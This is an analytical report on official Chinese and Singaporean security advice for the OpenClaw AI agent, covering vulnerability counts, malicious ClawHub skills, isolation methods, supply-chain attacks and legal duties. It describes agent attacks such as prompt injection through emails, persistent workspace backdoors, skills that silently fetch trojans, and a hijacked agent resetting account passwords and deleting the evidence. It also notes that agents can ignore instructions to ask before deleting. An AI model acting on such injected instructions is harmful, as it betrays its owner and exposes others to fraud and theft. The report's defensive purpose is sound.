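### What the vulnerability counts mean

The centre counted 258 vulnerabilities disclosed over OpenClaw's history and broke down 82 recent ones by severity:

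| Severity | Number | Share of the 82 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 12 | 15% |
| High | 21 | 26% |
| Medium | 47 | 57% |
| Low | 2 | 2% |

About 40% of these flaws were of high or critical severity. The main types were command and code injection, faulty access control, and path traversal, in which an attacker uses a crafted file path to get outside the permitted folder. Sangfor describes a path traversal flaw in OpenClaw's browser upload feature. An attacker could put "../" in a path to save a file almost anywhere on the computer, including among the scheduled tasks that run automatically.

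The total of 258 is harder to check because the centre didn't define what it included. Sangfor reports at least 110 vulnerabilities disclosed by 28 February, and elsewhere just over 80 listed in the international CVE catalogue by early March. It also cites a January Kaspersky audit that found 512. The centre's 82 may be the flaws with CVE numbers, and the 258 might include notices from OpenClaw's own developers, but this is a guess.

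These totals don't measure the danger to any particular owner. OpenClaw's developers had fixed more than 40 of the flaws by 26 February, and a fixed flaw threatens only people who haven't updated. Totals also rise when more researchers examine a program, as happened with OpenClaw after January. A count of the unfixed flaws in the current version would have been more useful, though nobody can know all of them. On 30 March, Qihoo 360 announced a serious flaw in version 2026.3.13.

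Some flaws also threatened people who had never exposed their Gateway. One, which researchers named ClawJacked, let a malicious web page reach OpenClaw through the owner's browser, as did the website hijacking flaw that WASOC described. Keeping the Gateway on a local address didn't prevent this, so these owners needed to follow the centre's advice on updates as well as on addresses.

### 336 malicious skills

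The centre reported that 336 of 3,016 skills examined on ClawHub contained malicious code, and gave this as 10.8%. The correct percentage is 11.1%, but 336 may be a typo for 326, which would match the 10.8%. The difference matters little in practice. The figures probably came from someone else's study. Sangfor lists a check by VirusTotal and OpenClaw that covered at least 3,016 skills and found at least 314 malicious ones.

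The centre also said that 17.7% of skills fetched material from untrusted third parties and 2.9% downloaded instructions or code while running. Only the second practice is clearly alarming, because it lets a skill's author change what the skill does after an owner has reviewed it. Fetching outside material is often a skill's purpose, as with one that summarises the news. It creates an opening for prompt injection but doesn't make the skill malicious.

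Other audits produced very different rates, again mostly because their definitions and timing differed. The security company Koi Security found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 in early February, or 12%. A month later it found more than 820 among 10,700, or about 8%. The number had more than doubled, but the share fell because ClawHub was growing so fast. Snyk, another security company, found security flaws in almost 37% of 3,984 skills but confirmed malicious content in only 76, about 2%. The Wire China's *How the OpenClaw Frenzy Is Testing China's AI Commitment* (2026) cites a third Snyk figure, 13%, for critical problems on ClawHub and another marketplace.

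The centre's sample covered about a sixth of ClawHub, which had 18,140 skills by 9 March. The 11% share of bad skills doesn't measure a user's chance of installing one, because a few attackers published many nearly identical skills and most users probably chose from a much smaller group of popular ones. Koi linked 335 of the first 341 bad skills it found to a single campaign. A figure weighted by downloads would show the danger better, but the centre didn't give one.

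The centre's advice to get skills from official channels is weak given its own statistics, since ClawHub is the official channel. According to Sangfor, anyone with a GitHub account more than a week old could publish there. VirusTotal had begun scanning new uploads, but removing a malicious skill from ClawHub didn't remove it from computers where it was already installed. The centre's other suggestion, to review installed skills and delete suspicious ones, is therefore more useful.

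The National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center later warned about malicious skills. MLex's *China flags 'OpenClaw' skill packages over malware risk* describes the center as a technical support unit for several authorities, including the internet regulator. Du Zhenhua, a senior engineer at the center, said in Huanqiu's *恶意代码风险凸显* that attackers had copied normal skills and added code to them. When an agent used an altered copy, it silently downloaded a trojan, a harmful program disguised as a legitimate one, which collected passwords and financial information.

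### The state security ministry's manual of 17 March

The Ministry of State Security published its "guidelines on raising lobsters" on social media, Asia Times reported. The ministry warned that an attacker who compromised OpenClaw could take over the device, steal data or manipulate the agent, according to MLex's *China warns users of risks from 'OpenClaw' AI agent, urges tighter controls* (2026). It identified malicious plugins, excessive permissions and poor maintenance as the main weaknesses.

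As Asia Times summarised it, the ministry's advice had three parts:

1. Check whether OpenClaw is exposed to the internet, what permissions and credentials it has, and whether its plugins are trustworthy.
2. Apply least privilege, limit what the agent works on, encrypt sensitive data, keep audit logs and run it in an isolated virtual machine.
3. Treat the agent as a "digital employee", with rules that keep its use compliant, secure and under control.

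The third part is a helpful comparison for people who don't know what least privilege means. A shop owner wouldn't give a new assistant the safe code and the house keys on the first day. The comparison is imperfect because an assistant who finds a strange order in the post can ask the owner about it, while OpenClaw may just carry it out. The owner also can't hold the agent responsible for a mistake.

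The ministry claimed that "lobsters" lack professional maintenance and patching. This is unfair to OpenClaw's developers, who fixed ClawJacked within 24 hours and, by CBINews' count, released 106 versions in 230 days. The claim is much more accurate for copies on home computers, where nobody is responsible for installing updates.

Its claim that malicious plugins are often stealthier than ordinary trojans is at least partly right. Sangfor found skills that waited hours or days before acting, split their code across several files, or hid instructions in a file type that scanners ignored. Other skills installed a known trojan, which antivirus software has a fair chance of catching.

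### Secrets, espionage and disinformation

An intelligence agency has to care much more than a technical body about who owns an exposed Gateway. The fault is the same whether the owner is a student or a weapons engineer, but one engineer's chat history could be worth more to a foreign government than those of thousands of students, and installing a patch afterwards doesn't get the information back.

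However, neither Asia Times nor The Wire China reports any mention of foreign spies in the manual. The ministry's phrase "core sensitive data" could cover a company's accounts or a person's bank details as well as state secrets. An account affiliated with the National Administration of State Secrets Protection addressed secrecy more directly, urging government agencies to be extremely cautious with OpenClaw. According to Global Times, the account pointed to the rapid rise in downloads from Chinese internet addresses.

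Shanghai Jian Qiao University warned that the company running the language model could return a tool call that makes the agent do something harmful on the user's computer. This danger would matter a great deal to an intelligence agency. Isolation would limit the damage, but updating OpenClaw cannot make a dishonest model provider trustworthy. The university therefore advised its staff and students to use only providers they trusted and to avoid unknown resellers.

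The ministry's clearest addition to the earlier warnings was disinformation. The Wire China reported that the ministry was concerned about attackers using hijacked agents to spread false information on social media and commit fraud. An agent with access to its owner's account could post a false rumour under the owner's real name, which friends would probably find more persuasive than a post from a new account with no history. The victims would include people who have never used OpenClaw, and the owner may lose no data.

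A leak in February suggests how this could happen on a large scale. Moltbook, a social network for OpenClaw agents, left its database open and exposed about 1.5 million authentication tokens, according to Sangfor. Such tokens generally let their holder act as the account's owner. The security company Wiz found and disclosed the leak, and Sangfor doesn't report that anyone used it to spread false information.

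The ministry's reported advice protects the computer better than it protects the public. A virtual machine can keep a hijacked agent away from the owner's files, but the agent can still post from any social media account it is logged in to. Logs would show the post only after other people had seen it. An owner worried about this would do better to keep the agent out of social media accounts or approve each post before it goes out.

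## The practice guide of 22 March and the draft standard of 31 March

CNCERT and the Cyber Security Association of China published a joint guide to using OpenClaw safely on 22 March. Unlike CNCERT's alert twelve days earlier, the guide had separate advice for ordinary users, companies, cloud providers and developers. On 31 March TC260 published a draft standard covering OpenClaw-style agents from installation to removal. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology had also announced trials of agents' trustworthiness for late March.

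### Ordinary users

CGTN, the international channel of China's state broadcaster, reported five pieces of advice for ordinary users:

- Install OpenClaw on a dedicated device, in a virtual machine or in a container, and keep it strictly isolated.
- Don't install it on an everyday work computer.
- Don't run it with administrator or superuser rights.
- Don't store or process private or sensitive data in it.
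- Keep it updated to the latest release.

The first two items are hard to reconcile for someone whose only laptop is also their work computer. Running a virtual machine on that laptop would be the cheapest way to follow the first item, but a strict reading of the second would rule it out. The two bodies probably meant that people shouldn't install OpenClaw directly on a computer they work on. But a virtual machine on an office laptop would still be on the employer's network.

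The guide from CNCERT and the association told ordinary users to keep private data out of OpenClaw. This went further than the NVDB, which had asked owners of a personal assistant to encrypt important information.

How much this rules out depends partly on the translation. CGTN wrote "private or sensitive data", but Cui wrote "sensitive personal data", which is narrower. China's Personal Information Protection Law uses a similar term for information that could seriously harm someone if it leaked, such as medical records, bank accounts, a person's movements and anything about a child under 14. A dinner guest list is private but probably not sensitive in that sense, so a user could give it to OpenClaw under Cui's translation but not under CGTN's.

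Nobody can follow either version exactly, because OpenClaw usually needs an API key for its model and access to a chat account, and both are sensitive. The practical aim is therefore to give it as few secrets as possible, preferably ones the owner can cancel.

This would still allow some popular uses. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* describes agents that write a daily briefing from more than 100 news sources, or search product sites to see how crowded a market is. Neither task needs private information. But the paper also describes an agent that turns meeting recordings into task lists, which would be hard to do without processing what colleagues said in confidence.

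The paper comes with a skill that changes OpenClaw's main security settings for the owner. This could help people who don't know what a superuser is, but they would have to trust another skill with control over their settings, and they would still have to supply the second computer themselves.

### Companies and developers

CGTN reported that companies and technical developers received "tailored security best practices", and Cui listed both groups among the guide's readers. Neither CGTN nor Cui described the advice, so English-speaking managers who relied on these reports would have learned little more than that there was guidance for them.

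The rule on private data would be hard to apply to companies unchanged. IMDA's examples of advanced uses include pulling figures from a company's internal dashboards, which a company could not do if it kept all its confidential data away from OpenClaw. A company that wanted to use OpenClaw this way would need rules on which data an agent may read and who may give it instructions. The NVDB had covered some of this in its advice on network segments, permissions and logs.

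"Developers" could mean the people who write OpenClaw, the people who write skills for it, or programmers who use it to write other software. All of them depend on code by strangers, and an incident in early 2026 showed how that can go wrong. Many programs use Axios, a free library for sending web requests. An attacker stole the publishing credentials of the person who maintained it, and the attack then worked like this, according to *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users*:

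1. The attacker published a malicious version of Axios under the maintainer's name.
2. Programs that depended on Axios downloaded the new version when someone installed or updated them.
3. The package ran a script automatically during installation.
4. The script identified the operating system and fetched a remote-control trojan for Windows, macOS or Linux.

The paper reports that this affected computers running OpenClaw. Their owners could have used the official version, avoided every suspicious skill and still received the trojan.

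A developer can reduce this danger by specifying exact versions of each library, blocking installation scripts and waiting a few days before adopting a new release. Waiting helps because a malicious release does the most harm to the people who install it first, but it conflicts with the usual advice to update promptly and gives attackers more time to exploit any serious flaw that the release fixes. A reasonable compromise is to install urgent security fixes at once and let other updates wait, although an attacker can label a malicious release as an urgent fix.

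### Cloud providers

The guide asked cloud providers to assess and strengthen the basic security of their servers, to build in suitable protection, and to improve the security of their data and supply chains. This was potentially the most useful advice in the guide, because a provider can protect customers who know nothing about security.

With one-click deployment, a provider prepares a disk image containing OpenClaw and its settings, and each new customer gets a copy. If those settings make OpenClaw listen on 0.0.0.0 without a password, every customer who doesn't change them may have an exposed instance. If the provider corrects the image, new customers get the safer settings without needing to understand network configuration.

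Correcting the image doesn't protect servers that customers have already set up. For those, a provider could scan its own internet addresses for exposed instances and warn their owners, or block port 18789 by default and let customers choose to open it. Blocking the port would cut off some people who use it to reach their agents remotely, so providers have a commercial reason to prefer warnings. Alibaba Cloud's help page *Your OpenClaw might be compromised! Secure it now* warns customers that a badly deployed copy could let an attacker take over the whole server.

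Providers can do less about what happens inside the agent. To detect that OpenClaw is following an instruction hidden in an email, a security tool would need access to the email or at least to the commands OpenClaw runs after reading it. The customer's private messages might then pass through another system, which the provider would also have to secure. A customer might reasonably accept a provider's scan for open ports but refuse a tool that reads the agent's conversations.

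### What a container, a virtual machine and a separate device protect

CGTN's summary lists the three forms of isolation as alternatives for ordinary users, but they differ a good deal in strength. Suppose a user installs a malicious skill that encrypts every file and copies every saved password it can reach. If OpenClaw runs directly on the user's main laptop, the skill can reach whatever the user's account can, which usually includes family photos and the browser's saved passwords.

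A skill running in a container has access to a separate set of files, but the container shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system that controls memory, files and hardware. An attacker who finds a flaw in the kernel may be able to break out of the container. On Windows and macOS, Docker, the most common container software, runs containers inside a small virtual machine, so an attacker would usually have to break out of that too.

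For most owners, the folders they connect to the container themselves are a bigger concern. An owner may connect the whole documents folder so that the agent can work with the files in it, and the skill can then encrypt that folder without breaking out of the container. Some online set-up instructions also give a container control of Docker itself. That is close to giving it the whole host, because it can start a new container with every folder connected.

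A virtual machine has its own operating system and kernel. Even if the skill gains administrator rights inside it, the skill must still exploit a flaw in the software that runs the virtual machine to reach the laptop. Such flaws exist but are rarer and more valuable, and few attackers would use one against a student. Shared folders and a shared clipboard are easier routes to the laptop's data. If the owner copies a bank password on the laptop while the clipboard is shared, a program in the virtual machine may be able to read it.

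A virtual machine also needs several gigabytes of memory for its own operating system. On a cheap laptop with 8 GB, it may run so slowly that the owner gives up and installs OpenClaw directly on the laptop.

A separate computer shares no kernel, memory or disk with the owner's main one, so a hijacked agent cannot use them to reach it. But the two computers are usually on the same home Wi-Fi, where the agent can look for the router, a camera or a backup drive with a weak password. Putting the separate computer on the router's guest network often prevents this. The owner also has to avoid signing in with their usual Apple, Google or Microsoft account, since synchronisation could copy photos and saved passwords to the new computer within minutes.

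| Method | What it protects | Common ways around it |
|---|---|---|
| Container | Host files that the owner hasn't connected to it | Connected folders, control of Docker, kernel flaws |
| Virtual machine | The host's files and operating system | Shared folders, a shared clipboard, flaws in the virtualisation software |
| Separate device | Everything stored only on the main computer | The home network, synchronised accounts |

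For a beginner, an old laptop that has been wiped is probably the best choice. Buying one costs more than using a container, but its owner is less likely to weaken the isolation by accident. A programmer who understands the settings may do just as well with a virtual machine.

The rule against administrator rights still matters in all three. A hijacked agent with those rights has more ways to attack the kernel from inside a container, and on a separate laptop it can switch off the antivirus software.

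### What an isolated agent can still leak

Isolation doesn't protect the data and accounts that the owner gives the agent, and many people's email accounts are worth more to an attacker than the files on their laptops.

Suppose OpenClaw runs on a wiped laptop with its own network connection, and the only valuable thing it can access is the owner's email. An attacker who has hijacked the agent asks an online shop to reset the owner's password. The shop emails a reset link, the agent opens it, and the attacker chooses a new password. The agent then deletes the shop's email. The attacker has taken over an account that the owner never connected to OpenClaw, without involving the owner's main computer.

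Isolation wouldn't have saved the Meta employee's emails either, assuming they were stored on a mail server, as most are, since the agent would have deleted them from another laptop too.

The agent's API key, notes and chat history are at risk too, and the model provider still receives every prompt. An owner can limit the loss by giving the agent a separate email address, an API key with a low spending limit, and read-only access where a service offers it.

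NVIDIA's *What Is the Easiest Way to Run an Always-On OpenClaw Assistant* (2026) recommends network controls and rules for routing requests to models in addition to a sandbox. NVIDIA was promoting its own product, NemoClaw, but its advice on network controls is sound. An agent that may connect only to its model provider and a news site can't send a stolen key directly to an attacker's server, though it could email the key if it were also allowed to send email. A list of permitted connections therefore works best for agents with a narrow job.

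*Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* cites tests across 47 attack scenarios, in which sandbox escapes and instructions hidden in outside material were the hardest attacks to stop. This gives some reason for caution about isolation in practice. However, "sandbox escape" can also cover an agent reading a file outside the folder it is supposed to use, which is much easier than breaking out of a virtual machine, so the results don't show that attackers routinely do the latter.

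Isolation also lets the owner throw the whole environment away after an attack. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* cites an experiment in which attackers planted lasting backdoors in an agent's workspace, the folder where it keeps instructions and notes. These attacks succeeded 95.5% of the time, even with models that strongly resisted ordinary prompt injection. Restarting the agent wouldn't remove such a backdoor, because the agent reads the same files again.

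With a virtual machine, an owner can return to a snapshot taken before the attack. Deleting a container may not be enough, since owners often keep the workspace outside it to preserve the agent's memory. On a separate laptop, the owner would have to wipe the disk and avoid restoring the old workspace from a backup. In all three cases, the owner also has to replace any keys and passwords that the attacker could have copied.

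### TC260's draft, from installation to removal

The draft covered installation, configuration, use and removal, according to MLex's *China's cybersecurity standards body issues draft guidance on OpenClaw AI agent* (2026). It also included measures on cloud security, supply chains and oversight within organisations. TC260 addressed it to individuals and organisations that deploy open-source agents.

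Removal deserves its own stage because deleting the program may leave much of the risk behind. The Gateway may still be running as a background service. The configuration folder may still contain API keys and chat history, and the permissions the owner granted in services such as Feishu or Gmail may still be active. Someone who sells the laptop could pass all of this to the buyer.

A thorough removal would go roughly in this order:

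1. Stop the Gateway and any scheduled tasks.
2. Save any work worth keeping, then delete the configuration folder, the workspace and their backups.
3. Cancel the API keys with the companies that issued them.
4. Withdraw the agent's access in each connected email, chat and storage account.
5. Delete the rented server, if there was one, including its stored disk images.

The third and fourth steps must be done on other companies' websites, so an uninstaller can't complete them alone. They are also easy to forget, particularly for people who pay someone else to remove OpenClaw. Those customers should cancel the keys themselves, because the person they paid may have seen them.

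The supply-chain controls deal with a problem that scanning alone can't solve. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* cites a study in which three scanners examined 67,453 skills submitted to ClawHub. Of the skills flagged, more than 80% were flagged by only one scanner and 0.69% by all three. The scanners looked for different things. VirusTotal mainly detects known kinds of harmful code, while SkillSpector looks for danger in the meaning of a skill's instructions.

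A company could reject any skill flagged by even one of the three scanners, but it would lose many harmless ones. If it rejected only the skills that all three flag, it would let nearly everything through. A short list of skills that someone in the company has tested and approved is more reliable, but someone also has to check each new version, and a small firm may not have anyone who can.

### Shadow agents

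TC260 asked organisations to manage "shadow agents", which employees deploy without approval. The name comes from "shadow IT", an older term for software and devices that staff use at work without telling the IT department.

A salesperson might run OpenClaw on a privately rented server, connect it to the company's chat system and have it answer routine customer questions, saving an hour a day. Without the company's knowledge, customers' names and orders now pass through that server and a model provider the company has no contract with. When the salesperson leaves, the agent may still have access to the chat system.

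A scan of office computers wouldn't find this agent. The company would be more likely to find it if it reviewed which outside programs can access its chat and email systems, and required an administrator to approve new connections. It could also look for unusual patterns, such as an account that answers within three seconds at four in the morning. These measures wouldn't catch an employee who copies text into an agent by hand.

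The NVDB had told companies to prohibit unapproved agents on their internal networks. MLex's summary of the draft refers to managing them, which could mean banning an agent, or registering it, checking its permissions and letting the employee keep it. If a company only punishes people, employees will probably report fewer agents but keep using just as many. An approved alternative gives the salesperson a reason to come forward, though it costs money and needs maintenance.

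### The exclusion of commercial products

TC260's draft left out commercialised systems, which would most clearly include finished products built on OpenClaw, such as MiniMax's MaxClaw. A one-click copy on a rented server is harder to classify, because the software is open-source but a company prepared and sold the set-up. The draft has measures on cloud security, so TC260 presumably meant to cover at least some of these copies.

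There is a reasonable case for the exclusion. A company that sells an agent chooses its settings, can update every customer's copy and has to obey the laws on online services. Someone who downloads OpenClaw has no supplier to rely on and has a greater need for instructions at each stage. Advice on closing a Gateway's port would also be little help to people who can't see the Gateway.

The exclusion doesn't mean that commercial products are safe. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* cites tests of OpenClaw and five related agents, including MaxClaw and KimiClaw, with a range of language models. All six had substantial security weaknesses, and the agents were far riskier than the same models used alone. MaxClaw customers have much the same reason as OpenClaw users to keep private files away from their agent.

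If an employer adopted the draft word for word, an employee who installed OpenClaw would have to follow it, but a colleague who subscribed to a commercial version and gave it the same files might not. The employer would do better to apply its rules on data and approval to both.

### What a practice guide is, and what happened to the draft

TC260's secretariat publishes practice guides to explain how to apply security laws and standards to a current problem. The guides are technical recommendations and rank below national standards, so "draft standard" is a slightly loose name for the 31 March document. Digital Policy Alert files it under "cybersecurity regulation" and MLex refers to "security requirements". Both terms make it sound more binding than it was.

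A practice guide can be an early version of a mandatory standard. In August 2023 TC260 published a practice guide on labelling AI-generated text and images, and two years later a mandatory national standard on the same subject took effect. Nothing so far shows that the OpenClaw draft will also become mandatory.

The public had a little over two weeks, until 15 April, to comment. Drafts of national standards usually stay open for about two months. The short period suited software that was changing every few days, but it gave small companies and individual users little time to test the advice and report what didn't work.

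It is unclear whether TC260 had issued a final version by December 2026. In June, Digital Policy Alert still labelled the draft "processing consultation", and the last event on its timeline was the close of comments. If the draft never became final, companies could still use it as a checklist, but they couldn't cite it as TC260's settled advice. A final version written before the end of August would need revising for OpenClaw 2.0.

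### The academy's trials and the grading guide of June

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology planned its trustworthiness trials for late March. It is not clear whether they took place on schedule or what the results were. The academy later helped produce a grading system for assistant agents, which it published with the state news site Xinhuanet and other organisations on 10 June. Xinhuanet's report on the system doesn't mention the trials, so there is no good reason to think the grades came from them.

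The system has five levels:

| Level | Name | Protection expected |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Basic | Meets minimum legal requirements |
| L2 | Advanced | Resists ordinary threats and keeps audit records |
| L3 | Autonomous | Resists fairly sophisticated threats throughout the agent's life |
| L4 | Collaborative | Protects work across several agents, devices or organisations |
| L5 | Self-governing | Resists persistent, highly skilled attackers, with several layers of defence |

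The grade names "autonomous" and "self-governing" describe how independently an agent acts, but the requirements describe how well its makers have protected it. An OpenClaw copy on a student's laptop can act very independently with almost no protection. The grades make sense as a rule that more independent agents need stronger safeguards, but a buyer could mistake L5 for a measure of capability.

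Assessors would examine documents and settings, attack the agent to look for weaknesses, and test the service it provides. The guide sets requirements for each step an agent takes, from reading input to working with other agents. These include separate memory for each session, a sandbox for actions and human review of dangerous operations. The guide adds stricter rules for some sectors. Agents that move money must have human review, medical agents may not replace a doctor, and government agents must keep data within the organisation's own systems and pass an ideological review.

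This is more demanding than anything CGTN reported from the March guide, but it is better suited to companies that build or buy agents than to people who install OpenClaw at home. It could also partly make up for TC260's exclusion of commercial products, if their makers choose to apply it.

The guide stresses that assistants need an authoritative store of knowledge to keep their answers accurate. Xinhuanet had an interest in this advice, and its report recommends the material of its parent, Xinhua News Agency, for that purpose. Accurate sources can reduce false answers, but they do very little against a malicious skill or an exposed Gateway, so a buyer shouldn't give them much weight when judging an agent's security.

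Any single grade also has to account for how much an agent's behaviour depends on its instructions. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* cites an early audit of OpenClaw, then called Clawdbot, that judged its behaviour safe in 58.9% of cases overall but in none where the user's intention was ambiguous. An assessor who gave only clear orders would have awarded a much better grade than one who wrote the way people usually write to an assistant.

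The agent can also change after the test. In another experiment cited in the same paper, attacks on a live copy of OpenClaw succeeded 24.6% of the time at first. After the researchers tampered with its skills, stored identity or memory, the rate rose to between 64% and 74%, depending on which they altered. A new installation's grade may therefore be a poor guide to the same copy after six months of downloaded skills and accumulated notes. Owners would need repeat tests, or at least a way to check whether those files had changed.

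In November the academy and 19 other organisations launched a voluntary pact on agent development. According to 中华网's *第一线DYXnet AI 安全方案* (2026), an article promoting a security product, the pact covers monitoring agents while they run, controlling their behaviour and cutting them off when something goes wrong. The article doesn't mention any outside check on whether members keep to it.

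## What the documents share, where they differ and what force they had

Chinese bodies published eight sets of advice on OpenClaw between 10 and 31 March. In the table, "none" means the text contains no advice on a point, and "not reported" means press summaries mention no such advice.

| Issuer (date in March) | Audience | Wording | Isolation | Updates | Skills | Logging | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
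| CNCERT (10) | Organisations and individuals | Advises | Strict, for example in a container | Prompt updates and patches | Signed, from trusted sources, automatic updates off | Full logs and audits | None |
| NVDB (11) | Companies, individuals, party and government bodies | Advises, but "forbids" six things | Container or virtual machine preferred; separate network segment in offices | Latest stable version, reminders on | Review code; refuse ZIP downloads, scripts and password requests | Detailed logs, always on | For deleting files, sending data and changing settings |
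| Industrial research centre (12) | Industrial companies | Advises, but "strictly forbids" direct links to control networks | Separate zone | Latest stable version and patches | Signed, from trusted sources | Continuous monitoring of any agent with system-level access | Only for granting system-level access |
| Notification centre (13) | OpenClaw users | Advises | None beyond a local or internal address | Prompt updates | Official channels; remove suspicious skills | None | None |
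| National Internet Finance Association (15) | Financial firms and consumers | Advises | Firms keep it off devices that handle money or client data | Fix vulnerabilities promptly | Be strict | None | None |
| Ministry of State Security (17) | OpenClaw users | Advises | Isolated virtual machine | Not reported | Check that plugins are trustworthy | Audit logs | Not reported |
| CNCERT and Cyber Security Association (22) | Ordinary users, companies, cloud providers, developers | Advises | Dedicated device, virtual machine or container | Latest release | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
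| TC260 (31) | Individuals and organisations | Recommends, in draft | Not reported | Not reported | Supply-chain controls | Not reported | Not reported |

### The common core

Seven of the eight documents covered where skills or other components come from. Six asked owners to install updates, and six asked them to keep OpenClaw separate from valuable data or systems. A company that acted on all three points would have followed most of the advice in any of the documents.

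Nearly all of this is ordinary advice for any program connected to the internet. Human approval matters more for an agent than for most software, because an agent can decide by itself to delete a folder that looks unnecessary. Only the NVDB is known to have recommended approval for individual actions. The industrial centre wanted companies to approve system-level access in advance, but after that the agent could act without further approval.

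The shared advice is sensible, but its repetition adds little to the case for it because the eight documents are not all separate assessments. CNCERT wrote or co-wrote two of them, two more came from bodies under the MIIT, and the industrial centre referred its readers to the NVDB's list.

### Automatic updates and update reminders

CNCERT told owners to disable automatic updates, and a day later the NVDB told them to turn on automatic update reminders. These instructions are compatible. In CNCERT's Chinese text, the advice on automatic updates appears in the item on plugins, next to the advice to install only signed ones. In the following item, CNCERT asks owners to update promptly and install security patches. The NVDB was writing about OpenClaw itself, and a reminder only notifies the owner of a new version.

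An owner can therefore turn off automatic updates for skills, turn on reminders for OpenClaw, and install each new version by hand after making a backup. Someone who read CNCERT's sentence as covering OpenClaw too could do the same.

The drawback is that the owner also has to update skills by hand, so a skill with a known flaw may stay on the computer for months, particularly if its author cannot tell users about the fix.

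### Where the advice really differs

The documents differ most on how strictly to isolate OpenClaw from other systems. If an accounting firm ran it in a container on a bookkeeper's laptop, that would fit CNCERT's alert of 10 March. It would not fit the stricter advice CNCERT and the association gave ordinary users on 22 March, to keep OpenClaw off everyday work computers. If the firm also moved clients' money, the finance association's advice would rule out the laptop altogether.

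These are mostly differences of degree, so the firm could satisfy all three documents by running OpenClaw on a separate computer that holds no client data. But the agent then couldn't help with clients' accounts, which is probably what the bookkeeper wanted it for.

The checks on skills also test different things. A valid signature shows who published a skill and that nobody has altered it since, but a criminal can sign a malicious skill too. A code review may catch a malicious skill that has a valid signature, so a company with a capable IT department could use both checks. The NVDB's three warning signs are still the most practical test for a beginner.

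### Singapore's advice in May

Singapore's IMDA published its case study on OpenClaw on 14 May. Two weeks later, Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA) condensed it into separate lists for individuals and organisations in *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026). Both documents are non-binding, like the Chinese ones, and give the same core advice. IMDA cited an English-language report on China's 22 March guide and, unlike the NVDB, named companies whose experience it had used, including Tencent, Microsoft and Grab.

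IMDA explained in more detail how to make the safeguards work. It wanted systems outside the model to enforce human approval, because an agent can bypass or "forget" an instruction to ask first. It also advised testing this before relying on it. For instance, an owner can ask OpenClaw to clean up a folder and check that it pauses, shows what it would delete and waits for an answer. The NVDB had also asked for approval before deletions, but an owner following its advice might have thought that typing "always ask before deleting" into the chat was enough.

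According to IMDA, OpenClaw by default keeps its logs in a temporary folder that the computer clears at every restart. An owner could therefore follow the NVDB's advice never to disable detailed logging and still lose the logs when the computer restarts. IMDA recommended moving them to a permanent folder.

IMDA also explained where to put keys, which CNCERT had not done when it warned against storing them as plain text in environment variables. The agent sends its request with a placeholder, which a separate program replaces with a real key from a secure store. A hidden instruction can't make the agent reveal a key it has never seen, although a hijacked agent could still misuse the service the key unlocks. This is good advice for a company with engineers, but it is far too much work for most home users.

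To isolate agents, IMDA preferred a dedicated device or a separate cloud server, and warned that "Dockers or VMs" alone might not be enough. It gave a shared kernel as the reason, but that applies only to containers, so the warning is too broad. IMDA's extra safeguards, such as restricting outgoing connections, are useful with both containers and VMs.

HKU's *智能体规范应用与创新发展实施意见- Chinese AI Agents Guidelines* (2026) contrasts China's "top-down" policy on agents with Singapore's "bottom-up" approach. It compares two documents that are broader than the OpenClaw advice: China's policy of 8 May and Singapore's general framework for AI agents from January. The contrast is weaker for the OpenClaw advice, since the NVDB also worked with agent providers and security companies.

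### Advice without penalties

None of the eight documents created a legal duty. China's Administrative Penalty Law allows only laws, regulations and formal government rules to establish penalties, and a security notice on a WeChat account is none of these. Even where the NVDB wrote "forbid", it was giving advice, and it couldn't fine a company for letting staff use unapproved agents on its network.

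The reported notices to state employees probably had more practical force than any of the public documents, because an employer can discipline staff who disobey.

Companies had legal duties that applied to OpenClaw as to any other software. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026), an overview from the law firm Han Kun, describes the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law as the basic framework for China's AI rules. The 2021 rules on vulnerabilities in network products are narrower but fit OpenClaw closely.

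| Law or rules | Relevant duties | How using OpenClaw could lead to a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law | Protect the network against intrusion, and keep network logs for at least six months | Leaving the Gateway open without a password, or keeping logs only until the next restart |
| Data Security Law | Manage data securely, and act at once on discovering a weakness | Leaving an agent connected to the order database after finding a malicious skill |
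| Personal Information Protection Law | Process only what is necessary, protect it, and meet extra conditions before sending it abroad | Sending customers' identity numbers to a foreign model provider without meeting those conditions |
| Rules on network product vulnerabilities | Makers report flaws to the MIIT within two days; organisations fix flaws they learn of in their own systems | Continuing to run a version that the company knows has a serious flaw |

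The Cybersecurity Law applies to "network operators", which include most companies that run their own networks. The Personal Information Protection Law exempts people who handle information for personal or family purposes, so someone who gives OpenClaw a list of birthday guests doesn't have the duties that the law places on companies.

The two-day reporting rule is harder to apply. A Chinese company that sells its own version of OpenClaw is fairly clearly the maker of a network product, but it is less clear whether the rule applies to volunteers who contribute code from abroad. The experts interviewed by Wang and Sun avoided this question by inviting anyone who found a flaw to report it to the NVDB, which would then organise a response under the rules.

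The NVDB's list links directly to existing duties once, in its office scenario, where the NVDB told companies to keep complete logs to meet audit and other compliance requirements. A company that didn't keep them because the list only made suggestions could still have broken the Cybersecurity Law.

### How ignoring the advice could hurt a firm after a breach

Suppose a travel agency with 40 staff runs OpenClaw on a rented server under an administrator account, with no Gateway password and no lasting logs. In April an attacker copies the passport numbers of 20,000 customers.

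Regulators could open a case without CNCERT's alert, because the agency already had to protect its network and its customers' information. But the laws require necessary measures without listing them for every program, so someone has to decide what was necessary for OpenClaw, and advice from the national emergency response centre is an obvious place to look. The agency could hardly claim ignorance, since CNCERT had publicly warned about exposed ports a month earlier. It also can't say that the precautions cost too much, because setting a password and using an ordinary account are free.

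If the customers sued, the Personal Information Protection Law would require the agency to compensate them for the harm it caused unless it could prove that it was not at fault. Without logs, the agency would struggle to show what the attacker did or what its own staff had done to prevent it. For serious violations, regulators can also fine a company up to 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5% of the previous year's turnover.

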